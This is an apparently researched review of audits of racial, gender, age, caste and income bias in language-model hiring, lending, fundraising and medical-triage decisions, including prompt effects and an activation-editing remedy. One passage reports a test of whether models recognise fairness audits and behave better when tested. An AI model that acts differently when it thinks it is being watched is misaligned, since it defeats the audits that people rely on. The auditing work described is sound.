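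In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received the higher average salary estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Giving the model the role of a fairness-trained expert did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers told the models to base the estimate on the name alone, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations, although that instruction may itself lead the models to rely on the name.

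Names were not the only difference between the versions. One applicant appeared both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might pay a technical lead more whatever the person's gender. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 résumés and swapped the descriptive words between the male and female versions, which let them measure the two influences separately. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average female estimate:

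| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior role, the male name, title and pronouns had a significant effect, of about 2%, only for Llama. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate for every model in both roles.

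This breakdown matters for the comparison with Gao and colleagues, whose pairs did not contain such descriptions. GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both studies, favoured women by 1.85 points in callbacks and gave the full male versions higher salaries, but it showed no significant male advantage in salary when the descriptions were identical. The results for DeepSeek still conflict, because DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points in callbacks, while the DeepSeek model in the salary study, perhaps a different version, estimated higher pay for a man than for a woman with the same description.

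Callback recommendations and salary estimates can favour different groups because a callback is a judgement about whether an applicant deserves an interview, while a salary estimate may be a forecast of what employers would pay. Women still earn less than comparable men, and a model that has learned this from its training text could predict lower pay for a woman while being slightly more likely to recommend an interview. Even if the forecast were accurate, an employer who based an offer on it would perpetuate the existing pay gap. Alternatively, post-training may make models less likely to reject women without changing their salary estimates, perhaps because a low estimate looks less like discrimination than a rejection does. Keita and colleagues did not test either explanation.

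Yes-or-no answers can also miss a change in how a model rates a candidate. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software job. MiniMax-M3's average score for the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. A small penalty for a candidate's name can likewise lower the score without changing the callback decision.

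In the salary study, models suggested few of the same job titles for male and female versions of the same résumé, but this is weak evidence of bias. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, the lists for men and women overlapped about as much as two lists from an identical prompt. The first suggestion was slightly more often a managerial job for male versions, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. This difference may come from the descriptions, because the wording for men included phrases such as "senior manager".

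The models in the salary study are old. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and the other three are of similar age. Gao and colleagues tested models from as late as April 2026, but several were small, cheap versions, and they ran GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would treat an applicant. They may still apply to tools in use, since an employer with thousands of applications has good reason to pick a cheap model and keep it as long as it seems to work.

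### When two candidates compete

Recruiters often have to choose between people, which makes small preferences more visible. Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 scenarios, including promotions, university admissions, mortgages and layoffs. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. Language models wrote the documents about each person, and none of the documents was a résumé. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

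The models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases where being chosen was good for the person. This fell to 54.1% when the gender field was removed and only the names were left. They chose the man slightly more often, in 51.3% of cases, when being chosen was bad, as in a layoff or an eviction. In a separate experiment, ethnicity had an extremely small effect on favourable decisions. The models chose White candidates slightly less often, and the effect disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field.

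Rozado's split of 56.4% to 43.6% is a gap of 12.8 points, far larger than any gender gap in the callback audit by Gao and colleagues. These gaps are not directly comparable, because models in the audit could advance both candidates or neither, while Rozado's models had to choose one. Rozado also cites earlier work in which models came closer to equal treatment when they assessed résumés one at a time.

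The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. The person listed first won 57.2% of the favourable decisions. This does not explain the preference for women, because the swapped design put each gender first equally often. The direction of the order effect also varies. In a comparison of stronger and weaker résumés by Roy and colleagues, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, the weaker résumé was more likely to win than the stronger one when it came second. An employer who enters candidates alphabetically could thus favour or disadvantage them by surname, even without any bias about groups. Averaging over both orders removes this effect but requires running the model twice.

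### Caste surnames in India

Most name audits use American racial categories, and their results may not apply to other kinds of social hierarchy. In November 2026, Roy and colleagues tested four models on 14 Indian job roles, from software engineer to surgeon. They compared surnames linked to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under the Indian constitution, with other Indian surnames. They found no statistically significant relationship between surname type and either scores or shortlisting decisions.

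Individual scores sometimes differed sharply between names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one version of a surgeon's résumé 30 out of 100 under the name Rahul Damor, from the protected group, and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. For a legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave Sneha Yadav, whose surname the researchers counted as protected, 78 and Sneha Jha 55. Roy and colleagues found these examples by searching the results afterwards, and some large differences would turn up by chance among so many scores. The examples also point in both directions, so they are better evidence of inconsistency, which can also harm applicants, than of caste bias.

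Other Indian evidence is mixed. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another by Rao and colleagues that found no significant effect of caste-related names in interview transcripts. Surnames are also an imperfect signal of caste, since people of different castes may share one. A model unaffected by surnames could still be influenced by a school, a village or an affirmative-action scholarship, none of which this test varied.

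### Older applicants and rejection by many models

Age disadvantages candidates more consistently than race or gender does. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten openly available models before and after post-training. They set up 760 contests between two invented graduates for jobs in 76 occupations. In each contest, they changed one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. Each model judged each contest 20 times, with each candidate listed first in half the trials. Candidates aged 35 or under counted as "young" and those aged 45 or over as "old".

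Post-training widened the disadvantage of older candidates by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the ten models shifted against them, and IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. After post-training, the penalty ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. Kline and colleagues found a penalty of only 0.6 points among human employers, although the forced choice between two candidates again makes the models' figures look larger. Age discrimination is also one of the claims in a class action against Workday, which makes hiring software.

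The researchers could examine intermediate versions of one family, the Olmo models. The age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing better-matched candidates. This suggests a less troubling explanation for part of the age gap. The researchers changed the graduation date but not the candidate's listed skills and experience, so an older candidate may have seemed to have taken twice as long to achieve the same things. A model that reads qualifications more closely might penalise that more. That would still be a poor reason to reject an older applicant who had left early jobs off a résumé, as many do.

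Bone and colleagues also measured what they call systemic exclusion, which occurs when many employers' tools reject the same person. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after.

If ten models each rejected half of the candidates independently, nine or more would reject the same candidate about 1.1% of the time (11 in 1,024). If the models always agreed, the figure would be 50%. Before post-training, the models already agreed more often than they would by chance, and post-training increased their agreement.

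Most of that convergence had little to do with demographics. Measures of how well the candidates matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks before post-training and 16.5% afterwards, while race, gender and age explained about 1.5% both times. Much of the rise in exclusion therefore came from models favouring the same better-qualified candidates, as employers would want. After post-training, however, the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterwards. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew in percentage points, but the ratio between their rates fell from nearly three to less than two.

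These rates do not measure what share of people the labour market would shut out, because all ten models judged the same candidate against the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas a real applicant meets different rivals at each company. The human evidence still makes the concern reasonable. When discrimination is concentrated in certain companies, an applicant can escape some of it by applying elsewhere. That would help less if most companies used models with a similar age penalty.

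### Explanations for the reversal

One possible explanation for the shift from favouring White names to favouring Black ones is that post-training meant to reduce bias went too far. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, suggests this explanation for the results of an audit by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, which covered 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. When the researchers changed only the names and pronouns in application materials, the models rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The result held when they reworded the instructions or removed the interview transcripts. The summary warns against treating the outcome as a "fairness fix".

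The uneven pattern across groups fits this explanation. Törnberg tested 19 recent models and found a small advantage for Black names but a large penalty for African American English. Bone and colleagues found that post-training widened the age gap in most of the models they tested. Developers might get such results if they trained mainly against the best-known signs of discrimination, such as a Black or female name.

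Gao and colleagues also argue that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, as if a single correction had shifted both preferences. Their figures give this little support. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.31 across the 13 models with complete data, and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no significant racial gap.

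Bone and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the same models before and after post-training. On average, post-training improved the position of Black candidates by about 1.5 points. Nearly all of that came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, in which a penalty of around seven points against Black candidates shrank to almost nothing. In the other eight models, the average shift was close to zero, so any preference for Black names was mostly present before post-training. Overcorrection may therefore explain the preference in some models, but not in general. Rozado suggests that such preferences could come from the original training text or from material written by earlier models, but he did not test this.

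The callback audit gives limited evidence that models are moving towards neutrality. The gap for OpenAI's three commercial models went from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Most of the later gaps are also smaller than the human gap of 2.1 points. But three models from one developer are a short series, and other recent models do not show the same trend. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, favoured Black names by 1.04 points, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, by 1.60. Gao and colleagues rightly object to gaps in either direction, since a White applicant whom a model rejects because of a name has as much reason to complain as a Black one.

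The design of the test could also partly explain the reversal. Young and Matthews cite a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and the choice between rating and ranking mattered about as much as demographics. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates in interview decisions with realistic details. Averages can also hide differences within a group. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which women received higher scores but Black men received lower ones.

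GPT-3.5-turbo might have differed from later models because it had a lower cut-off for a "yes". The wording of the prompt cannot by itself explain the difference, because all 14 models received the same prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates, so the answers that differed by name were mostly about the few candidates it judged weakest. The later models advanced between 13% and 78%, so theirs were about stronger candidates. If a model favoured White names among weak candidates and Black names among strong ones, the apparent direction of its bias would depend on its cut-off. Researchers could test this by collecting numerical scores for all the candidates and comparing the models at the same callback rate, but Gao and colleagues collected only yes-or-no answers.

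## Loans, interviews and triage: how the request itself changes the outcome

The résumé audits used different models and names, and they also gave the models different tasks. Even with the same model and applicants, the wording of a request, the background included and the form of answer requested can all change the gap between two groups. In a 2024 mortgage experiment, one line in the prompt produced a large racial gap in loan approvals, and adding a sentence removed it.

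### A mortgage application with race on it

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, first run in April 2024, that used 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application three invented ones: 640 (fair), 715 (good) and 790 (very good). At each score, they made one version with a Black applicant and one with a White applicant, for 6,000 versions in all. In the prompt, they listed details such as the loan amount, property value, income, debts, state and race, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and which of 15 interest rates to offer.

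The model recommended approval for 96% of the White versions and 87% of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also suggested interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points, so the label "Black" lowered approval as much as losing about 120 points of credit score (8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61). This figure is so large partly because the model approved nine in ten applications and credit scores made little difference. For interest rates, where scores mattered more, the equivalent was about 30 points. The gaps were wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points for approval and 0.47 for the interest rate.

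All eight models in the study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval gaps varied widely. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of White applicants and 42% of Black ones, while GPT-4 and Meta's two Llama 3 models showed no significant gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all White applicants but only 74% of Black ones. When it declined, it often cited the mention of race.

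Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that lenders are unlikely to show a model an applicant's race, which they are not allowed to use in the decision. When the researchers replaced the race line with a distinctively Black or White name, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest-rate gap to 0.10. When they instead used cities with many or few Black residents, the interest-rate gap was 0.06 points and there was no significant approval gap. Leaving out the race line, which the researchers had added, would therefore have prevented most of the disparity.

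To test whether differences in risk could justify the model's use of race, Bowen and colleagues examined 1,000 approved loans with known repayment histories. Black and White borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments. Yet when the prompt disclosed race, the model suggested interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers with similar credit. The researchers conclude that the disparity is unlikely to maximise profit. However, the repayment comparison has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

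### One sentence against bias

Bowen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. They also tried a more legal wording, which told the model to comply with the Fair Lending Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Their regression results show how each instruction changed the outcomes for both groups:

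| | "Use no bias" | Comply with lending law |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate, White applicants | +0.2 points | −4.2 points |
| Change in approval rate, Black applicants | +8.8 points | +1.9 points |
| Remaining approval gap | none | 2.4 points |
| Change in interest rate, White applicants | −0.11 points | +0.18 points |
| Change in interest rate, Black applicants | −0.32 points | +0.08 points |
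| Remaining interest gap | 0.14 points | 0.25 points |

With the plain instruction, the approval gap closed because more Black applicants were approved. With the legal one, it narrowed mainly because fewer White applicants were approved, and Black applicants were given slightly higher interest rates than before. Reporting only the gaps would make both instructions look like improvements.

Newer evidence on lending is less encouraging. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications and never stated the applicant's race. Each application appeared once with its own neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's minority percentage and its relative income, and the researchers matched the incomes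 closely. Three of the four small open models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions more often. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% when the same applications listed a mostly White neighbourhood.

Agarwal and colleagues tried three anti-bias instructions, one of which told the model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics. The instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps, and under some conditions the gaps grew. The models were much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. The applications were also harder cases, since real lenders had denied all of them but had approved 92% of those that Bowen and colleagues used. The earlier experiment had already found larger gaps for riskier loans.

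The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version. An applicant who wants to reapply has to address those reasons, so an audit of approvals alone would have missed this disadvantage.

### Company details in a hiring prompt

Earlier studies of hiring had also found that a simple instruction removed nearly all bias. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) tested whether this still held when the prompt included background an employer might add. They took up to 120 real résumés for IT jobs, varied the names and pronouns, and asked language models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs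 on fairness. The figures below average over all four.

Without company details, the racial gaps averaged about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. The gap reached nearly 12 points in Mistral Small 24B. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same directions. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text left the gaps about the same size.

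The four open models show how much the interview rates also changed. Positive gaps favour Black candidates:

| Model | Interview rate without company details | Racial gap (points) | Interview rate with Meta's text | Racial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | +1.9 | 40% | +11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | +10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | +0.5 | 83% | +3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | +0.5 | 80% | +2.1 |

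These rates suggest that the company text may have exposed a preference the models already had. A model that interviews nearly everyone has few borderline candidates, so a slight preference for one group rarely changes a decision. The two models that became much stricter developed the largest gaps. Among the commercial models, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning brought the interview rates back up and shrank the gaps. Adding to the prompt that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews widened the gaps again.

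Strictness is probably not the whole explanation. Under the longest instruction, GPT-4o chose to interview 72% of candidates without company details and 74% with Meta's text and a request for reasoning. Yet the racial gap went from about 1 point in favour of White candidates to 5 points in favour of Black candidates. But with so few résumés, comparing two single conditions is noisy.

The size of the gap also depended on the instruction, but the effect differed between models. One instruction warned against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups. With Meta's text, Mistral's gap was 4 points under that instruction and 13 to 15 under the other three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same instruction left a gap of 11 points, twice as large as under the instruction to check for hidden assumptions. Karvonen and Marks report no results without any instruction, so their experiment shows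 that the instructions failed to remove the gaps, but not whether they made them smaller or larger.

Two later studies outside the United States support the doubts about using instructions to reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) examined Japanese-language hiring and found that all five models favoured women even when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore, where languages and hobbies still gave clues to ethnicity and gender. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and increased it in some models. In this study, the models favoured men with Chinese or Caucasian markers over women with Malay or Indian ones, so the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found is not universal.

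Detecting bias requires comparing outcomes, because a model's explanations may not reveal it. Karvonen and Marks searched the model's written reasoning in the conditions where they had found significant gaps in outcomes, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. For one of these résumés, the model gave two explanations that each sound reasonable alone. It accepted the candidate named Tamika Williams because her military IT skills were transferable, and rejected the one named Todd Baker partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

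### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks proposed a remedy that does not depend on the model following an instruction. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. These numbers can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which a concept such as race often corresponds roughly to a direction. The researchers looked for that direction and removed the differences between applicants along it:

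1. They ran invented decision scenarios through the model and averaged the activations separately for texts about White people and texts about Black people. Call the two averages r₁ and r₂.
2. They subtracted r₂ from r₁, divided each number in the result by its usual amount of variation, and scaled the whole list to a length of 1. This gave a direction, u.
3. They measured how far along u each average lay and took the halfway point: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
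4. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u measures how far an activation lies along the race direction. Suppose the two averages lie at 4 and −2, so the halfway point is 1. An activation at 3.5 moves back by 2.5, one at −1.5 moves forward by 2.5, and both end up at 1. Everything at right angles to u stays the same, so the model can still use the candidate's skills and experience. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every position in the text. In early trials, they set the value to zero instead of the halfway point, which left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

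With Meta's text, the edit brought the average racial gap of all four open models to within 0.6 points of zero. It also reduced the gap when the résumé indicated race through a college instead of a name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White university. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B then favoured candidates from the Black colleges by about 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured candidates from the mostly White universities by 1.0 and 2.2 points respectively. Since the direction came from invented scenarios unrelated to these résumés, it seems to capture something fairly general about how the models represent race.

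The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, with the largest drop in Gemma 3 12B. After the edit, that model selected 67% of candidates for interview, up from 53%, and nobody tested whether its choices were better or worse. Some individual instructions still produced larger gaps, including one of 5.4 points in favour of women. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who uses a closed commercial model cannot apply it.

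### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The form of the answer can also affect the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) argued that audits disagree about the direction of bias partly because they test different kinds of judgement. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, using more than a million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to typical length and content. Varying the names to signal four racial groups and two genders gave 600 appeals. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

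When the models rated appeals one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian claimants. When they ranked appeals, they placed Asian claimants an average of 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions lower, though that could be chance, and Black claimants ranked about the same as White claimants. The evidence that ranking reverses the advantage is therefore firm only for Asian claimants, and the differences are very small in both tasks.

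In the money task, the models' behaviour depended on whether the comparison was obvious. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the claimants different stories, with each group paired equally often with each kind of story. Equal splits fell to 2%, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. An equal share among the four claimants would have been $2,500 each.

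The rise from $36 to $121 is weaker evidence of hidden prejudice than it first appears, because some of it may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, and random variation inflates such averages, as Lum and colleagues showed for other measures of disparity. Different stories leave plenty of room for random variation, which equal splits rule out.

The claimants' stories had a much larger effect than their names. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people whose own choice had caused it. Among claimants with stigmatised problems such as alcoholism, those who described steps towards recovery received $795 more than those who did not. Many human donors make similar distinctions, but a welfare office might have good reasons not to.

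### A test of 40,726 requests

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each area, they combined each of 12 invented files with 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four files at a time. The study used 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

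Before collecting the data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men) in each combination of three areas and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance alone, so they applied a statistical correction. None remained significant after it. Black names were rated about 0.05 points higher than White ones in both hiring and lending, roughly half of Lukk's figure. These differences would have been significant without the correction, so a small real advantage remains possible.

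For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the callback gap was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval less than one point wide. The interval is that narrow because changing the name almost never changed the decision. With only 12 files, this may be because few of them were borderline, and in the mortgage experiment the gaps were largest for the weaker applications. The prompts also left out the company details that Karvonen and Marks had used, so the null result does not contradict theirs.

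### What the null result excludes

A study that finds nothing needs to show that it could have found something. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them:

| Disparity planted | Disparity recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
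| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The ranking penalty Lukk reported is about as small as those two, so the planted disparities alone could not rule it out.

For hiring, the researchers added 600 sets of four candidates to the disguised version of the ranking test, bringing the total to 750, and had each of the five models rank every set. They disclose that they decided to add these sets after seeing the first results. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude an effect of a given size, ruled out any ranking penalty larger than 0.052 positions, which is below Lukk's 0.067. But Lukk's figure was for Asian claimants, while the new estimate compares Black and White names. It rules out a penalty of 0.067 positions for Black applicants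 in hiring, but is weaker evidence about Asian applicants.

The study could reliably detect ranking gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either area. The ratings were more precise, and with them Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three areas.

Their rankings also allowed ties, unlike Lukk's, so some of the original reversal may have come from forcing the models to choose between equal candidates. When the researchers ran Lukk's own appeals through their five models, both effects were in the same direction as in the original study, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

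### List order and recognition of the test

The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. This was roughly twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran could separate the effect of order from that of race because each racial group appeared in each position equally often. Averaging over different orders removes the order effect here too, and four orders are enough to put each of four candidates in every position once.

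The study also casts doubt on a common explanation for equal treatment in obvious tests, that models recognise a test of racial bias and behave better. The models tied four files every time when the files differed only in names that signalled different races, but they also did so when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. Identical qualifications are therefore enough to explain the ties, whether or not the models recognised the test.

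To check whether the models recognized the tests, the researchers showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. When choosing from a list of options, the models labelled 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests. They gave the same label to 74% of the control requests, which contained no comparison between groups, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer. When answering in their own words, they identified 89% of the obvious tests and only 2% of the disguised ones. These answers show only how a model describes a request afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its original decision.

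### What an audit of one prompt can certify

An audit of one prompt can establish an upper limit for the average gap between the tested groups, for a particular model, request and set of files, but that limit may not hold for long. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their original mortgage prompt with GPT-4 Turbo after three months, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points. They did not report repeating the "use no bias" version, so it is unclear whether that instruction would still have closed the gap. Changing the model can matter more, since Gao and colleagues found that newer models did not show GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names.

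The audit also has to measure the output that the employer or lender will use. Keita and colleagues found that the same model could look different depending on whether they examined its salary estimates, job suggestions or written recommendations. Some results hold across formats. Bone and colleagues found that post-training shifted models against older candidates whether the models chose between two people or rated one person at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that having the models submit answers through a software function, as an automated system would, made no detectable difference. But these findings cover particular models and tasks, so an employer cannot assume they apply to its own system.

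Mistakes in the test can also look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants in one version appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The researchers then found that the Black names were attached to weaker files in that part of the test. When they compared the same files, the difference almost vanished.

An employer checking whether a hiring tool treats groups alike would therefore need to test the full prompt, including any company text, at the interview rate it plans to use and with enough borderline applicants. The audit should also state the smallest gap between groups it could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of no gap could mean either that the tool treats the groups alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

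## Medical advice: patient labels, and labels the model adds

The triage test by Vohra and Ravikiran, which found no significant differences, used only names to signal race and sex. Most medical audits state the patient's group outright, as a doctor's note might, and they include groups that a name cannot signal, such as homeless or low-income patients. These labels sometimes change a model's advice a great deal. Models also add labels of their own. Requests for a typical case of a disease often do not specify the patient's race and sex, so the model chooses them, and its choices can differ widely from the real patient population.

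### Emergency cases with 32 kinds of patient

*Nature Medicine* published one of the largest audits of stated labels in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. This produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution in New York. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple statistical tests, according to a later review, *AI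 health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

The most striking result is that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as a baseline, but accounts differ on what that baseline was. The review compares these patients with other groups, while the published abstract, reprinted in Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated. The difference matters because a model that over-recommended assessments for everybody could exceed the clinical need sixfold without treating any group differently. The ratio also doesn't show how common the recommendations were, since a sixfold difference could mean 12% instead of 2%, or 90% instead of 15%.

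The effect sizes are clearer in an earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which used 500 cases and 23 groups. The mental health question had a yes-or-no answer, so a difference of 1 between two groups' average scores would mean that the model always recommended an assessment for one group and never for the other. Labelling a patient as homeless raised GPT-4o's average by 0.84, and labelling the patient as a transgender man raised it by 0.58. Across all nine models, labels such as Black, homeless or transgender raised the urgency score by only 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase in urgent care for Black patients is statistically significant but small, whereas some of the mental health effects were large enough to change the advice for most patients in a group.

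Extra care can be appropriate. A homeless patient may need a hospital bed because they have nowhere safe to recover, and some patients would welcome a mental health assessment. But an unnecessary assessment takes time and could lead a doctor to look for a psychological cause of a physical symptom. The income gap is easier to judge, because two patients with the same symptoms need the same scan whatever they earn. The models may have been predicting, without being asked to, what each patient could afford.

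Prompting reduced the bias but did not remove it entirely. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from UCSF CODEX, a University of California programme on diagnosis, reports a reduction in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

### The same test with GPT-5

Later in 2025, much of the same team repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 emergency cases that physicians had checked, presenting each case once with each of 32 labels and once without a label. They asked the same four questions about urgency, testing, treatment and mental health. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and it did worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o.

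A rate of 100% means that the patient's complaint no longer affected the answer. How much of this was due to the label depends on how often GPT-5 recommended an assessment for the same cases without the label. Still, this comparison is the closest to a like-for-like test of an older and a newer model, and it shows no improvement.

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) found effects in the opposite direction in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. They wrote 100 emergency cases and gave each to 12 models in 34 versions. They asked five yes-or-no questions about each version and repeated everything ten times, for 2.04 million answers. Compared with a version that had no label, the models referred Black transgender women for mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often, Black homeless patients 9.1 points less often, and homeless patients in general 7.7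 points less often. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, whereas the 2025 study had found less testing for them.

The two studies share two researchers and a similar method, so the reversal probably comes from the change of complaint or of models. The referral may have meant something different in each study, though nobody has tested this. In a mixed set of emergencies, a mental health assessment is usually an addition to physical care. Anxiety can cause dizziness, so referring a dizzy patient can amount to a judgement that nothing is physically wrong. Whatever the reason, a hospital cannot assume that an effect found for one complaint will run in the same direction for another.

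### Unclear symptoms leave more room for labels

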